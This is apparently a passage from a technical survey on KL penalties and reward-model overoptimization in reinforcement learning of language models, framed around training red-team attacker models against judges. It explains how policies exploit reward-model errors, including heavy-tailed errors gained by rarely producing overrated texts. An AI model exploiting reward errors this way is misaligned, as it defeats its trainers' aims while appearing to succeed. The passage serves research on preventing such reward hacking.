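A correctly measured penalty can still fail if the reward contains errors. In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter model to combine given numbers into a target value. With a reward that checked the arithmetic, performance kept improving without a KL penalty. With a learned reward model, performance rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level as the policy exploited the reward model's mistakes. A strong KL penalty hindered learning and a weak one did not prevent the decline, so the researchers restricted the policy to the tokens to which the reference model gave the highest probability.

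Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had studied this decline systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. A policy optimized against a small model was then scored by the large one. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

true score = d · ( a − b · log d ), where d = √KL

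with a and b depending mainly on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The score rises at first, peaks and then falls. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at a divergence of 20 nats, and by 148 nats the policy is no better than the reference.

For an attacker, the measured score would be the success rate according to the judge, and the true score would be the rate of real failures. Plotting both against KL divergence from the reference model would show how far the attacker can move before its gains come mostly from the judge's errors. The divergence at which the true score peaks would be a better basis for a KL target than a coefficient borrowed from another paper. The curve may not carry over to joint training, because changes in the defender alter the reward that a given attack earns.

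In these experiments, an explicit KL penalty did not improve the true score at a given divergence. It could therefore keep a policy from moving past the point where the true score peaks, but it did not raise that peak.

### Errors too large for a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the penalty can give no protection when reward errors are heavy-tailed, so that extremely large errors are rare but still common enough for a policy to exploit. The policy can gain a great deal of measured reward by occasionally producing the most overrated texts and otherwise behaving like the reference.

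Suppose the judge's error averages zero under the reference and exceeds a level t with probability 1/t³. A policy copies the reference, except that with probability 10/t it writes a text whose error exceeds t. Its measured reward rises by at least 10, and its KL divergence from the reference is at most (10/t) · log(t³).

| t | Share of overrated texts | Gain in measured reward | KL divergence, at most |
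|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.0004 |

The gain stays the same while the divergence approaches zero, so no fixed β prevents the exploit. Almost every output is unchanged, and true quality does not improve. When errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, the paper shows that weakening the penalty can produce policies of very high true quality. The researchers also tested existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so this failure is a possibility for future rewards more than an observed fault of current ones.

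A bounded reward rules out this extreme case. If a judge scores from 0 to 1, as in AdvGRPO, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average score to √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.21 can add at most 0.32. A judge's error can change a score by at most 1. Group normalization complicates this slightly because it can turn a single high score among many low ones into a reward of several standard deviations.

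The reward that Perez and colleagues used has no upper limit in principle, because −log(1 − p) grows indefinitely as the classifier approaches certainty. If 1 − p were uniformly distributed near zero under the reference model, the reward would have an exponential tail. Although such a tail counts as light, the normalizer in the formula for the best policy would be infinite for any β of 1 or less, which includes every setting they used. Optimization would then push the attacker toward ever more extreme classifier scores, limited only by numerical precision. Capping the reward would prevent this with little downside.

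Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL is too weak to prevent overoptimization in preference training, and they add a chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference. By a standard inequality, the gain from reward errors is at most their standard deviation under the reference times the square root of this divergence. In the example with t = 1,000, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 while the KL divergence is at most 0.21, so even a small coefficient on the chi-squared term would make the penalty larger than the reward gained from the exploit.

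That protection suits defenders better than attackers. If an attacker learns to always write a prompt that the reference model would produce one time in a million, its KL divergence is 13.8 nats and its chi-squared divergence is about a million. A chi-squared penalty would suppress a rare prompt that really works as strongly as one that only fools the judge. For attackers, a bounded reward and a second judge that checks apparent successes would address the same risk without discouraging rare prompts.

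### What a paper needs to report

To make its β interpretable, a paper needs to give:

- the numerical size of every reward, any caps, and the typical standard deviation during training;
- whether normalization comes before or after the penalty, and whether it covers a group, a batch or a role;
- the estimator, whether it enters the reward or the loss, and whether gradients pass through it;
- whether the reward and the penalty are summed or averaged over tokens, the usual length of the texts, and whether hidden reasoning counts;
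- the reference model, and whether it changes during training;
- the number of updates, the number of gradient steps on each batch, and any filtering of samples.

The most useful addition is the divergence that training produced, reported separately for the attacker and the defender, in nats per text and per token. Both units matter because a small drift per token can add up to a large one over a long answer, as Dhouib and colleagues measured. The estimate should come from fresh samples of the final model, and for the defender it should cover ordinary requests as well as attacks. Two systems with the same β may have moved very different distances from their references, and a reader can compare those distances without knowing how either system scaled its rewards.
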